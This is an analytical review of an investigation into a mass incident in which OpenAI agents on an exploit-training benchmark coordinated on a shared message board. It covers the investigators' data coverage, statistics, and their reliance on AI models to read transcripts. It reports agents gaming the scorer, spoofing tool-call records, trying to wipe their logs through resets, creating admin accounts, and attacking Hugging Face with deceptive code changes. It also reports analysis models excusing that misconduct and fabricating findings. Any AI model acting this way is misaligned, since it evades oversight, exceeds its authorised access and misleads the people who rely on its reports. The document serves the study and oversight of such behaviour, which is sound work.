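On the second visit, an analysis agent took a random sample of 100 messages, excluding files, and searched the roughly 285 transcripts for agents that had written or read them. The investigators judged which messages were about attacking Hugging Face by looking at what those agents were doing at the time. They counted 15 such messages and had found the author of only three.

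Three out of 15 is 20%, but a sample of 15 is small enough for chance to make a big difference. Wijk and colleagues give no margin of error. A standard way to calculate one is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true shares that fit a result reasonably well and copes better with small samples than simpler formulas do. If *n* is the number of messages, *p* is the share traced and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the formula is:

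(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For three out of 15, this comes to (0.328 ± 0.240) ÷ 1.256, or about 7% to 45%. The whole range is below 50%, which seems to support the investigators' 7 August statement to OpenAI that the selected set appeared to contain only a minority of the attack's activity.

However, the interval accounts only for chance in picking the messages. It is valid only if the search found every author in the transcripts, and the search had not. OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail for the same 15 messages and found six of their authors, so the first search had missed at least half of the authors in the set. Six out of 15 gives an interval of about 20% to 64%, which includes values above one half. From these 15 messages alone, the investigators were probably right that they had a minority of the activity, but they could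 not be sure.

OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. It took 2,000 random messages and kept the roughly 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face. It could trace 25% of these to an author in the 285 transcripts.

| Test | Authors found | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investigators' search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7–45% |
| OpenAI's closer search for the same messages | 6 of 15 | 40% | 20–64% |
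| OpenAI's larger test | 25% of about 300 | 25% | 20–30% |

The larger test is much more conclusive, since even the top of its range is well below half. The result is also easier to believe because OpenAI chose the 285 transcripts and had no obvious reason to want a low figure.

A bigger sample does not correct for missed authors, however. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI's search missed some, so the true share is probably slightly above 25%, and OpenAI estimated roughly 30%. An increase from 25% to 30% implies that the search missed about one in six of the authors in the set. If it had missed half of them, as the investigators' first search did, the true share would have been about 50%. The 30% estimate therefore depends partly on how thorough OpenAI's search was, which the Wilson interval does not account for.

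The 30% is a share of messages about the attack, which is what OpenAI's test measured. Cotra said on the podcast that the set had roughly 30% of the agents that took part on the board. That cannot be right, because 285 transcripts would be only 24% of 1,200 agents even if every agent in the set had used the board. The agents in the set must have posted more than average about Hugging Face, as one would expect of agents chosen for signs of intrusion.

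For the same reason, the set probably contained less than 30% of what the agents did on the board other than the attack. Before the attack, they mostly looked for ways to fool ExploitGym's scorer, and an agent that did only this would have been less likely to match OpenAI's search terms. The two tests did not measure that share because both counted only messages about Hugging Face.

Patel suggested to Cotra on the podcast that without this one check, the investigators might have missed the true extent of what had happened. He may be right, although they had suspected since the first visit that their data was incomplete. The check gave them a figure for the gap that OpenAI could verify for itself. The investigators reported the gap on 7 August, and on 12 August OpenAI sent them its own estimate of roughly 30% and invited them back to work on a more complete set of transcripts it had collected.

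## The third visit: a nearly complete set of transcripts

Before returning to OpenAI's offices on 15 and 16 August, the investigators listed what they would need to check a new set of transcripts for gaps. They sent OpenAI the list, adapted from the broader proposal they had made ten days earlier, on 13 August, and OpenAI replied the next day that it could provide most of the items. All the graphs and most of the analysis that Wijk and colleagues published come from this third visit.

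### One text search

OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July, 1,074 of them from HPIM and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. It had found them with a single text search for the name of the part of Artifactory that held the main message board, followed by "zz", the letters agents began their messages with. The investigators had outlined a similar search in their proposal. Together with the earlier set of about 285, this made about 1,300 distinct transcripts, which implies that the two sets had roughly 180 in common.

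OpenAI had built the earlier set by looking for signs of the break-in, so most of the agents in it were attackers. The new search matched any agent that had come across the board, including those that read a few messages and went back to their tasks. The investigators could therefore now say that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

The new set also allows a rough comparison between the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for about 10% of the 1,196 transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that it made up only about 5% of the attackers, or about 35 agents. If both figures are right, around 30% of the Sol agents that came across the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% of the HPIM agents. The 5% is a rounded estimate, so the real difference could be much smaller or larger.

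A simple rule also lets people work out what it excludes. That was much harder with the earlier search, which combined many keywords, some of them still secret. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that different keyword searches produced slightly different sets of transcripts, and that there was no obvious way to collect every agent involved.

OpenAI still ran the search itself, and the investigators could not look inside its systems to confirm that they had received every match. But they could check for missing transcripts, because OpenAI had given them the message board dump on 31 July, before they came up with message tracing. If OpenAI had later withheld the transcripts of some agents that posted on the board, those agents' messages would still have been in the dump, and the investigators would have been unable to find who wrote them.

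### What the search could miss

The search would miss an agent that used only the first July message board, which was in a different part of Artifactory, or one that exchanged files only through outside services. It would also miss an agent whose only contact with the main board was in a lost part of its transcript. The search covered only ExploitGym runs by two models, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that other models were responsible for a small part of the activity.

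Roughly 100 transcripts from the earlier set were not in the new one, so the old keyword search had found some runs that the new search missed.

A bigger limitation is that the investigators had almost no transcripts from agents that never found the board, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Their percentages therefore describe agents that had already encountered many other agents trying to cheat. They don't measure how HPIM behaved on its own or explain why some agents found the board while most did not. OpenAI had the other runs, so it could study the second question, and it found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to end up on the board.

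### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators then repeated the tracing test. They took a random sample of 100 messages, excluding files, that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July. An analysis agent searched all the transcripts for the action that had written each message, and tried other methods if its first search failed. The August tests on the earlier set had counted only messages about attacking Hugging Face, but this one counted messages on any subject, so it measures how much of the whole board the transcripts cover.

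| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the author, but a container reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely author, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that probably wrote a script that sent the message, but not when the script sent it | 1 |
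| Found no author | 1 |

These numbers add up to 101, but in their text Wijk and colleagues account for 100 messages: 93 with a known action, six more with a likely author and one with no likely author. They may have counted one message twice. One of the three messages sent after a transcript ended came from a script an agent had left running, so it would also fit the row about scripts.

Whichever row is wrong, the investigators found an author for about 99 of the 100 messages. The Wilson formula used for the earlier tests gives (1.009 ± 0.027) ÷ 1.038, or a range of about 94.6% to 99.8%. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. This is probably right, but the sample alone does not prove it, because the lower limit is slightly below 95%.

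That percentage applies to messages, and the share of agents could be lower. Agents posted about 70,000 messages other than files in those seven days. If the set lacked another 100 agents that had each posted five times, their 500 messages would be 0.7% of the total, and a sample of 100 messages would have about an even chance of including none of them. The test is good evidence that no major participant is missing, but it can't give an exact count of the minor ones. Tracing can't detect agents that only read the board, but the text search should have found most of them, since a transcript includes what an agent read as well as what it wrote.

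### The missing tenth

Most of the transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown number end too early. The investigators found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages, and they estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board. The Wilson interval for 93 out of 100 is about 86% to 97%, so the true figure could be a few points below 90%.

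Some of the losses came from container resets, which restarted an agent's working environment and erased the most recent part of its transcript. A reset also returned the agent's memory to an earlier point, but its messages stayed on the board. The investigators traced two messages to erased periods. Both came from the same agent, which later saw them on the board and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

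Wijk and colleagues also estimated these losses by working out how long some of the resets had lasted and assuming that the others were similar. By this method, resets had erased 7.5% of what the agents did after finding the board. They think this is too high and put the real figure at 3 to 4%, but readers can't check the correction because OpenAI removed the reasons for it from the published version to protect its intellectual property. The tracing test supports the lower figure only weakly, because two messages out of 100 would fit a true share of anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%.

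In the three cases where a transcript ended too soon, the agent's message appeared on the board about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the last recorded action. A script sent the message that appeared after three and a half hours. That agent may already have finished, with only its script still running.

The missing tenth of the activity is not a random sample, because it includes the ends of some runs, when agents submitted their answers. Wijk and colleagues did not carefully investigate which forms of cheating the agents finally used. They also think their searches found less about submissions than they should have, partly because these endings are missing and partly because so many agents stopped suddenly on 12 July. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of what the agents planned than of how their attempts to cheat ended.

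### Falsified entries in the transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain spoofed tool calls, which are false entries about what the agent ran or what the computer returned. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, but the investigators used the same records.

In one example, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. In their summary on Redwood's website, Wijk and colleagues describe all the cases they saw as easily noticed tests of this kind.

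The falsified entries were easy to notice mainly because the agents had not altered their reasoning. Cotra explained on the podcast that an agent would write that it was about to falsify an entry, the next command and its result would not match, and the agent would then write that it had worked. The investigators also searched for agents planning to disguise their chains of thought to fool the scorer, and found none. If the agents had also disguised their reasoning, this way of catching them would have failed.

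The technique's limits also helped the investigators. An agent had to prepare it through actions that appear in its transcript, and any information the agent received through it would appear there too. But after that preparation, the agent could hide what it was running.

The figure of 96 is a minimum. The search that produced it missed some known cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board, and may have missed others because the transcripts have gaps. Wijk and colleagues expect the true share to be somewhat higher.

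It is harder to know whether agents also made serious falsifications, beyond the tests, because a good one would be difficult to detect. The investigators looked for subtle cases, and for agents that had falsified many entries to achieve some further goal, and found neither. They argue that tampering that removes all evidence of itself is much more sophisticated than these simple tests, so if agents had managed it, some transcripts should show attempts of intermediate quality.

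This argument is reasonable, particularly because the agents worked on the problem together and posted their progress. A real breakthrough would probably have prompted a lot of discussion on the board. The investigators noticed no messages announcing one, but they did not search thoroughly, and they had opened only a small fraction of the files that agents shared.

The tracing test also makes it unlikely that agents falsified many of the commands that posted messages. If an agent had secretly run a command to post on the board, its message would be in the dump with no matching action in its transcript. The investigators found the matching action for 93 of the 100 messages and had an innocent explanation, such as a reset, for most of the others. But the test can't detect other false entries, and an agent trying to fool the scorer had more reason to falsify the record of how it had captured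 its flag.

OpenAI writes in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with 96 transcripts containing false results. OpenAI may have meant only that no agent had changed the logging system or rewritten an existing log. But a log that accurately records a false result would still mislead anyone who relied on it about what the agent had done, so even on this reading OpenAI's sentence is too reassuring.

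### Whether agents erased anything

Agents also tried to change what their transcripts already contained, but the investigators saw none succeed by 13 July. The agents often edited or deleted log files on their own machines, but the transcripts came from a different logging system, so these edits did not change them.

Some agents hoped to trigger a container reset deliberately, because it would wipe the recent part of their record. A successful attempt would have erased its own evidence, but the investigators are fairly confident that no agent had succeeded by 13 July. The agents described a long series of failed attempts on the board, which a reset could not erase. There is weak circumstantial evidence that agents accidentally caused some resets while experimenting with ways to falsify entries, which would account for a few of the gaps in the transcripts.

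### Whether the message board was intact

The tracing test compares the transcripts with the message board dump, so it depends on the dump being reliable. The investigators searched the transcripts for attempts by agents to edit or delete messages and found some, but none that succeeded. They also saw little reason for agents to remove messages, since the board was useful to the agents.

The weak point is the time just before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have used their administrator rights to change messages on 19 July. But the investigators report elsewhere, and OpenAI confirms, that agents obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory itself on 13 July. Agents therefore had closer to a week than a day in which they might have altered the board. When OpenAI responded on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had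 created.

The staff also disabled 311 storage areas in Artifactory that agents had used for messages, whereas the dump covers only one part of Artifactory. OpenAI estimates that the dump contains at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory, but only for the period in scope. The two figures are compatible if agents created most of these areas after 13 July or hardly used them, but OpenAI does not reconcile them.

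Among the later entries in the dump, the investigators found signed messages from a group of agents that had rediscovered the board after 13 July. These agents had copied the practice of signing from the earlier agents, which is a good sign that at least part of the July conversation was still there for them to read.

A more direct test would have gone in the other direction, from the transcripts to the dump. The investigators could have taken a random sample of messages that, according to the transcripts, agents had successfully posted, and checked whether each was still in the dump. If agents had deleted many messages, some of the sample would have been missing. Wijk and colleagues do not report such a test. They did build a separate database of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts alone, far more than they found in the dump. They attribute most of the excess to messages that agents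 tried and failed to post, for instance because they were too long. That is plausible, but messages that agents posted and someone later deleted would also add to the excess.

### What rests on OpenAI's word

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, but they had no originals to compare the transcripts with. The tracing test would probably have revealed whether OpenAI had removed many of the actions that posted messages, but it could not have detected the removal of a few sentences of reasoning, because reasoning leaves no trace on the board.

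There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the transcripts contain a lot that embarrasses the company. Still, the attestation is weaker support than the coverage figures, which came from a test the investigators ran themselves. They could have checked the attestation by comparing a random sample of transcripts with the originals on OpenAI's systems, but the agreement gave them no direct access to those systems.

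### What the fuller records changed

Cotra said on the podcast that the investigators uncovered the story of the agents' large projects only on this third visit, when everything "clicked into place". Having nearly all the transcripts helps explain why. To find out whether an order on the board had any effect, an investigator needs the transcripts of both the agent that sent it and the agent that received it. A random 30% of the agents would include both members of a given pair only about 9% of the time, while 99% of the agents would include both about 98% of the time. The first set was not random, and agents working together on the attack were probably more likely to appear in it together, so 9% may be too low, but many exchanges must still have been missing one side.

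With both sides, the investigators could follow a project from the agent that proposed it, through the agents that worked on it, to the result. They could also sort messages by project, which had been difficult when they had only the clipped text of the messages.

The new transcripts also settled most of the investigators' doubts about names, because they could now trace virtually any message to the agent that wrote it. They found that a name on the board usually belonged to one consistent agent. There were exceptions. On 13 July, for example, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. Counting messages by name alone would credit some to the wrong agent, but apparently not many.

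The investigators also corrected their misreading of "PHASEONE" on this visit. The agent that started the main board had named itself after its task, and a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget took a similar name and carried on the first agent's work. What the investigators had taken for a shared plan was often this second agent handing out work. They estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it, which suggests a true share between 17% and 48%.

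Having more transcripts was probably only part of the reason the investigators discovered the spoofed tool calls. If 7% of the earlier 285 transcripts also contained them, the investigators had about 20 examples on the second visit and didn't recognise them. They found the first cases by following up an earlier search for deception, then ran a new search specifically for tampering. The return visit gave them time to do this.

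The investigators could not redo all of their earlier work in two days. The finding that agents often knew the attack was outside their task still comes from checks of between 10 and 30 transcripts in the earlier, selected set. On the second visit, the investigators could not identify the agent that first introduced signed messages because its transcript was not among the 285. It may well be among the 1,300, but they ran out of time to look.

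## How AI agents read the transcripts for the investigators

By the third visit, the investigators had nearly all the relevant transcripts, far more text than three people could read, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Much of what the investigators published therefore depends on how well that model read the transcripts and whether it reported its findings faithfully.

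### The amount of text

OpenAI removed some figures about the length of the transcripts from the published report, so the average of 5 million tokens assumed here is only an illustration. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would contain 6.5 billion tokens, or nearly 5 billion English words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 325,000 hours to read them, which is more than 160 years of full-time work. A single transcript would take 250 hours, more than the 216 hours the three investigators would have had between them if they had each read for twelve hours a day on all six days.

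Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts in length to about 10,000 typical novels. That is under a million tokens per transcript, which looks low because most were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even so, 10,000 novels would take one person about 30 working years to read.

A model can read much faster, up to the limit OpenAI set on how many tokens the investigators could process each minute. On the same assumption of 6.5 billion tokens, the rising limits work out as follows:

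| Visit | Tokens a minute | One pass through all transcripts | Twelve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 million | about 160 minutes | 32 hours |
| Second | 180 million | 36 minutes | 7 hours |
| Third | 400 million | 16 minutes | 3 hours |

Actual times would have been longer, because the agents also reread passages and wrote reports. Still, the higher limit made it practical to search everything for a dozen behaviours in a two-day visit.

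The limit wasn't the only obstacle on the first visit. The investigators had at most 285 transcripts, and by the same arithmetic one pass through them would have taken about 36 minutes, but they checked only 10 to 30 at a time. According to Wijk and colleagues, they did this for speed and didn't improve their setup enough to search the full set until the second visit.

The agents read faster than the investigators, but they also gave them well over a thousand pages of analysis to read. At two minutes a page, that would take one person more than 33 hours. Wijk and colleagues found that the reports were hard to understand and often left out the most important findings.

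### How a sweep worked

The investigators' main tool was the classifier sweep, in which a model checks every part of every transcript for one specified behaviour. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, so GPT-5.6 Sol went through each transcript one window at a time. For each window, it listed the most relevant passages, if any. It explained what was happening in each passage, assigned a subcategory where one applied, and rated the passage's importance or interest from 1 to 5, with a reason. The investigators wrote the rating guidelines with AI help.

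An analysis agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample that included passages from every subcategory. It went back to some of the transcripts for context and sometimes told another agent to read a whole transcript and answer questions about it. Finally, it wrote one or more documents describing how common and how serious the behaviour was, with the most noteworthy examples. The investigators read these documents and checked as much as they could against the transcripts.

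Analysis agents often managed large groups of other agents, some of which had agents of their own, so there could be several layers of agents between a person and the original text. Greenblatt points out that a single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the data, and that agents may themselves have trouble getting informative work out of the agents under them.

The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of about 1,300 transcripts. They had developed eight on the second visit and added four on the third.

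| Behaviour the model looked for | What the investigators did with the results |
|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face or helping the attack | Used them to count the attackers |
| Communicating outside the main message board | Used them to assess gaps in the data |
| Deleting or changing board messages | Used them to assess whether the board was intact |
| Attacking others as a step towards Hugging Face | Read the analysis quickly |
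| Taking part in large joint projects | Left most of the analysis unread |
| Forming teams and coordinating work | Left most of the analysis unread |
| Helping other agents without clear benefit to their own task | Drew many examples from them |
| Deceiving humans | Used them, with examples |
| Evading automatic security checks | Left most of the analysis unread; took examples from the second visit |
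| Tampering with transcripts | Did further analysis to find successful cases |
| Manipulating the chain of thought to fool the scorer | Used them |
| Trying to warn humans | Used them, after removing false alarms |

The investigators left three of the twelve analyses largely unread because they ran out of time. Two of these covered joint projects and teamwork, which became central to the published account. The investigators worked out how those projects developed mainly by following messages from one agent to another. The messages show what happened in particular projects, but the unread analyses might have helped show how typical those projects were.

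A sweep's design also limits what it can find. If an agent planned something in one window and did it in another, each half might look harmless to the model. A sweep might also miss an operation that several agents divided among themselves, since no single transcript would contain all of it. The investigators partly made up for this by having agents go back to the transcripts and by tracing messages between senders and readers.

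Robin Sloan raises a broader objection to delegated reading in *Digital pantograph*. Sloan argues that a model asked questions about documents will answer them, whereas a person who reads the documents will also come up with new questions. The spoofed tool calls fit this argument because the early search for deception did not target them.

Sloan's description slightly oversimplifies this case. The investigators themselves read many board messages and chunks of many transcripts. Analysis agents picked most of these chunks, OpenAI's researchers suggested some, and others were random. The investigators also told one agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up, but it found some real conflicts between agents. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people had driven the investigation and had been "sort of rooting around".

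### Sorting the messages by subject

Towards the end of the third visit, the investigators built their separate database of about 110,000 messages to find out what the agents were writing about. They started from the transcripts, which gave the model a record of what an agent was doing when it wrote or read a message.

In each context window, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. A message counted as read only if the agent had done something with it beyond seeing it. The model noted each message's type and summarised it. The investigators then matched messages written in one transcript with messages read in another to identify the senders and readers.

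Besides the failed attempts to post, the database contains some duplicates. Wijk and colleagues think they counted between 2% and 10% of messages twice.

To sort the entries, an analysis agent turned the investigators' rough notes about the agents' projects into 56 categories. Another analysis agent built a system in which GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from the same family as Sol, assigned each message to a category. The investigators did this at the last minute and had no chance to check how much of the surrounding context Terra received. They combined the 56 categories into broader groups. Terra was very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so they merged those two groups as well.

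The published charts of how the agents' projects grew and shrank come from this database. They are probably good enough to show a large shift, such as hundreds of agents turning to Hugging Face on 11 July. They are much weaker evidence about small differences between projects, because AI models processed each message in several steps. Sol decided which messages mattered and what they meant, an agent drew up the categories, and Terra applied them, so a mistake in an early step would carry over into the charts.

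Sol's importance ratings visibly change the results. At 16:00 on 11 July, a majority of all messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the share was about 90% among those that Sol rated as very important. In an appendix, the investigators weight each message by the square of its rating, so a 5 counts 25 times as much as a 1. This is a sensible way to stop trivial messages from dominating a chart, but if Sol overrates one kind of message, the chart will give that kind far too much weight.

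### Errors

Wijk and colleagues worry about errors, bias and deception by the analysis agents. They are most sure of the errors, because they caught several.

One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. The second mistake could have been especially harmful because the investigators spent much of their time trying to learn how their sets of transcripts differed and what each set left out.

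The sweeps raised false alarms and missed real cases. The search for agents that considered warning humans returned ten results, of which only three to six were genuine. The sweep for communication outside the main board completely missed one channel, which the investigators learned of from the sweep for deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues think the sweep for tampering missed cases mostly because spoofing is complex and happens in background processes that were hard for the model to follow.

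When a sweep returns only ten results, false alarms are easier to handle than missed cases because a person can read all ten. Nobody can read everything the sweep didn't flag, so people usually find missed cases only by luck or through a different search.

The final sweep found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%. Wijk and colleagues suspect that the model reading the transcripts interpreted the final definition too narrowly, so the 20% is best read as a minimum.

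The analysis agents' summaries also had gaps that were hard to fill later. In one published story, an agent was under pressure to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task. The analysis agent did not make clear whether it had confirmed that the experiment went ahead. The investigators added the story away from OpenAI's offices, so they could only say that the agent appeared to have decided to run it.

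Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", the slang word for careless AI-written material. He writes that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident, very hard to understand or missing key details. The investigators tried to check the most important claims by hand, and asked the agents to present their evidence clearly enough for a person to judge. The main findings are therefore probably more reliable than the smaller stories reported with them.

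Wijk and colleagues cite METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as earlier evidence that agents have much worse judgement and reliability than human experts. They found better instructions helped somewhat, but they believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

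### Taking the agents' side

The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Unlike random errors, which can point in different directions, this skews many conclusions the same way.

The investigators' clearest example concerns an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the case did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive, which made its account substantially misleading. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the behaviour, it replied that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the agent that proposed the change had received approval from the board and, as far as it knew, might have had approval from the owner of the code.

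The "board" was the message board where the agents were organising the attack. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job. The comparison is fair, and it also shows why a second opinion from the same model is a poor safeguard. The second agent shared the first one's bias and took it further.

Charitable readings can be right, though. In another transcript, an agent considered a method that would look "less suspicious". This could mean it wanted to avoid people's attention, but an analysis agent argued that the context was about an automatic filter. That may well be correct. The investigators included the case among the strongest known examples of agents trying to evade humans, and put the analysis agent's objection in a footnote.

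Wijk and colleagues think the bias may have made the agents' reasoning and deception seem more innocent than they were, and may have made the agents' work seem more impressive and better coordinated than it was. For example, if an agent wrote that it had made a major breakthrough, a sympathetic reader might repeat the claim without checking it. The first distortion would make the incident look less alarming and the second would make it look more alarming, so correcting for the bias could make the published account either more or less alarming.

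### Whether the model could have deceived them

Cotra said on the podcast that it would have been very hard to tell if Sol had been trying not to show the investigators the most concerning material, and that their method was "completely not robust to that".

The investigators had several reasons to worry. Sol agents had worked with other agents on activity they knew was unwanted. Reading thousands of pages about agents helping each other might also make a model more likely to consider doing the same. Sol also had a record of cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated the model in June, the results depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. METR's "time horizon" measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, Sol's was 11 or 270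 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

Cheating on a software test is different from protecting other agents in an investigation, so this record is only indirect evidence. METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, because this suggested people would notice more serious problems too. That reassurance is weaker here because nobody could read most of the material the model was describing.

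Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lies, but they are not confident that they would have noticed one. Cotra's explanation is that AI agents are sloppy anyway, so if one leaves out something important, a person will probably assume it was careless and move on.

Sol could have missed the spoofed tool calls at first because it was hiding tampering or because it did not understand what it was looking at. The second explanation is much more likely, because Sol found dozens of cases once the investigators asked specifically about tampering. Sol's handling of the malicious change to Hugging Face's code also looks more like bias than deception. Both analysis agents described the change too favorably, but a model trying to conceal it could have left it out of the report.

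Cotra does not believe that Sol was deliberately holding back, and Greenblatt writes that the investigators had no strong reason to expect sabotage. The published report also contains a lot of damaging evidence that Sol found. This makes a general cover-up very unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence that Sol didn't leave out a few of the worst cases.

Findings that something happened are more reliable than findings that it did not. When an analysis agent quoted an agent planning to cheat, the investigators could look up the quotation in the transcript. They could not check in the same way a report that the agents hardly ever thought about deceiving humans, because only the model had read all the transcripts. OpenAI's unfinished search adds little evidence, since it may well have used similar models.

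Sol agents apparently joined the attack less often than HPIM agents, but this finding needs similar caution because Sol did the sweep that counted the attackers. If Sol was less likely to flag transcripts of its own agents, the difference would look larger than it was. There's no evidence that this happened. With only 122 Sol transcripts in the main set, a text search for Hugging Face's addresses would have been a quick first check.

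### Whether the investigators should have used GPT-5.6 Sol

The obvious objection to using Sol as a reviewer is that it was reviewing its own conduct. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved, but it may have been closely related to HPIM, the model behind the rest. On the podcast, Patel described HPIM as a version of Sol with extra training in persistence. Sloan imagines a deceptive model that reads the transcripts of its "cousins", hides their misconduct and reports that it found none.

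Wijk and colleagues accept that this was a limitation, but say a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Three people could not have read even one transcript of 5 million tokens in that time. They would have had to rely on text searches and a few excerpts, and would probably have missed most of what happened.

This explains why the investigators used AI, but not why they used only OpenAI's models. The only models they name, Sol and Terra, come from the same family. They do not say whether they asked to use other companies' models, or whether OpenAI would have allowed it.

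OpenAI could understandably have refused to allow some rival models, because using them in the normal way would have meant sending the raw reasoning of an unreleased OpenAI model to a rival's computers. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would have avoided this because OpenAI could have run it on its own machines. Setting it up would still have taken time, and the investigators had only six days. Even so, spending a few hours running one or two of the most important sweeps through an unrelated model would probably have been more useful than some of the analysis they never read.

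On the podcast, Patel argued that using several independent kinds of model would make it more likely that one would report a conspiracy. Cotra doubted that open models could keep the most advanced ones in check, because they would be much less capable. She is probably right about supervising an advanced agent while it works. But checking another model's reading of transcripts is easier, because a weaker model could still flag passages that Sol had passed over for people to judge. Cotra also suggested that two parties who distrust each other, such as the United States and China, might one day jointly train a "Swiss" AI to investigate both sides.

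In six days, the investigators used AI agents to turn more text than they could have read into a detailed account. They could not rely on that account without checking it, and they had far too little time to check. Albergotti concludes that using AI to counter AI "came up short" in this investigation, which is fair as a description of those limits but too strong if it means that the method failed.

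Greenblatt worries mainly about the future. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, yet the incident was still not easy to understand. He thinks AI systems are getting better at large, harmful projects faster than they are getting better at helping people understand such projects. The agents in this case also wrote their reasoning in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than humans. If later agents reason in a form that people cannot read, the investigators' method may stop working.

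### Checks that could separate the three problems

Error, bias and deception can all produce the same misleading summary, so a good check has to distinguish between them. Wijk and colleagues report no systematic checks of this kind beyond their spot checks, but several would have been possible.

The quickest check is to run the same sweep twice. On the assumptions above, this would take about 16 minutes at the highest limit. Passages that appear in only one run show how much of the result is due to chance. A repeat run can't reveal bias, because a model that is too sympathetic in the first run will probably be too sympathetic again.

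People could also judge a random sample of passages, including many that the model had not flagged, before seeing the model's verdicts. If the model consistently rated misconduct as less serious than people did, that would suggest bias, whereas ratings that were sometimes too high and sometimes too low would suggest ordinary error. Cotra said that METR already has both people and models check transcripts for cheating in its own evaluations.

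Reading whole transcripts would not be practical, because one of 5 million tokens would fill about 7,500 pages. The case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covered 6,390 test transcripts, but many of those were dozens of pages long, which a person can read in full. Three people could read 300 passages of 2,000 tokens each in about ten hours apiece. If they found no trace of a behaviour in 300 passages that the model had not flagged, they could be 95% confident that it had missed the behaviour in no more than about 1% of such passages.

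That would be useful for common behaviours, such as helping other agents, but not for rare ones. The 6.5 billion tokens contain more than 3 million passages of that length, so 1% could still mean over 30,000 missed passages. To measure how well a model finds rare behaviour, the investigators could have planted invented examples in copies of the transcripts and counted how many it found. If it found 45 out of 50, its true success rate on similar examples would probably be between 79% and 96%. The invented examples would have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the worst real cases look like.

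A model from another company would help most with bias specific to Sol. If that model plainly called the malicious change to Hugging Face's code an attack while Sol kept excusing it, the investigators would know that Sol's account needed correcting. Agreement between the two would be less informative, because models from different companies may share some habits. It would still make deliberate concealment less likely, since both models would have to hide the same things.

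Deception is the hardest of the three to test for. One test is to plant two versions of the same misconduct, one committed by an AI agent and the other by a human hacker. A careless reader should miss about as many cases of each. If Sol missed or excused many more of the cases involving AI agents, that would suggest bias or deception, and its chain of thought might help show which. A biased model would probably reason its way to a charitable interpretation, while a deceptive one might write that it had recognised the misconduct and decided not to mention it.

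METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning in its June evaluation, but Wijk and colleagues do not report searching their analysis agents' reasoning for signs of deception. This would have been a natural check, because the agents in the attack wrote openly about their plans to fool the scorer. Finding no such signs would not have proved that Sol was honest, since a model might recognise the test or leave its real reasons out of what it wrote.

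## What the investigators concluded on the seven questions

Wijk and colleagues call their answers to the seven questions preliminary. Their account of what the agents did is well supported because they could compare transcripts with board messages and with events that OpenAI and Hugging Face had logged. They relied more on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts to explain why the agents acted as they did.

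### The models and their instructions

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on HPIM and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. The tracing test matched nearly every sampled board message to a run of one of these two models, so any other model could have made only a small contribution.

Sol's part was small, but its agents did more than read the board. OpenAI describes one agent that repeated another agent's break-in on a different Hugging Face server, and another that copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

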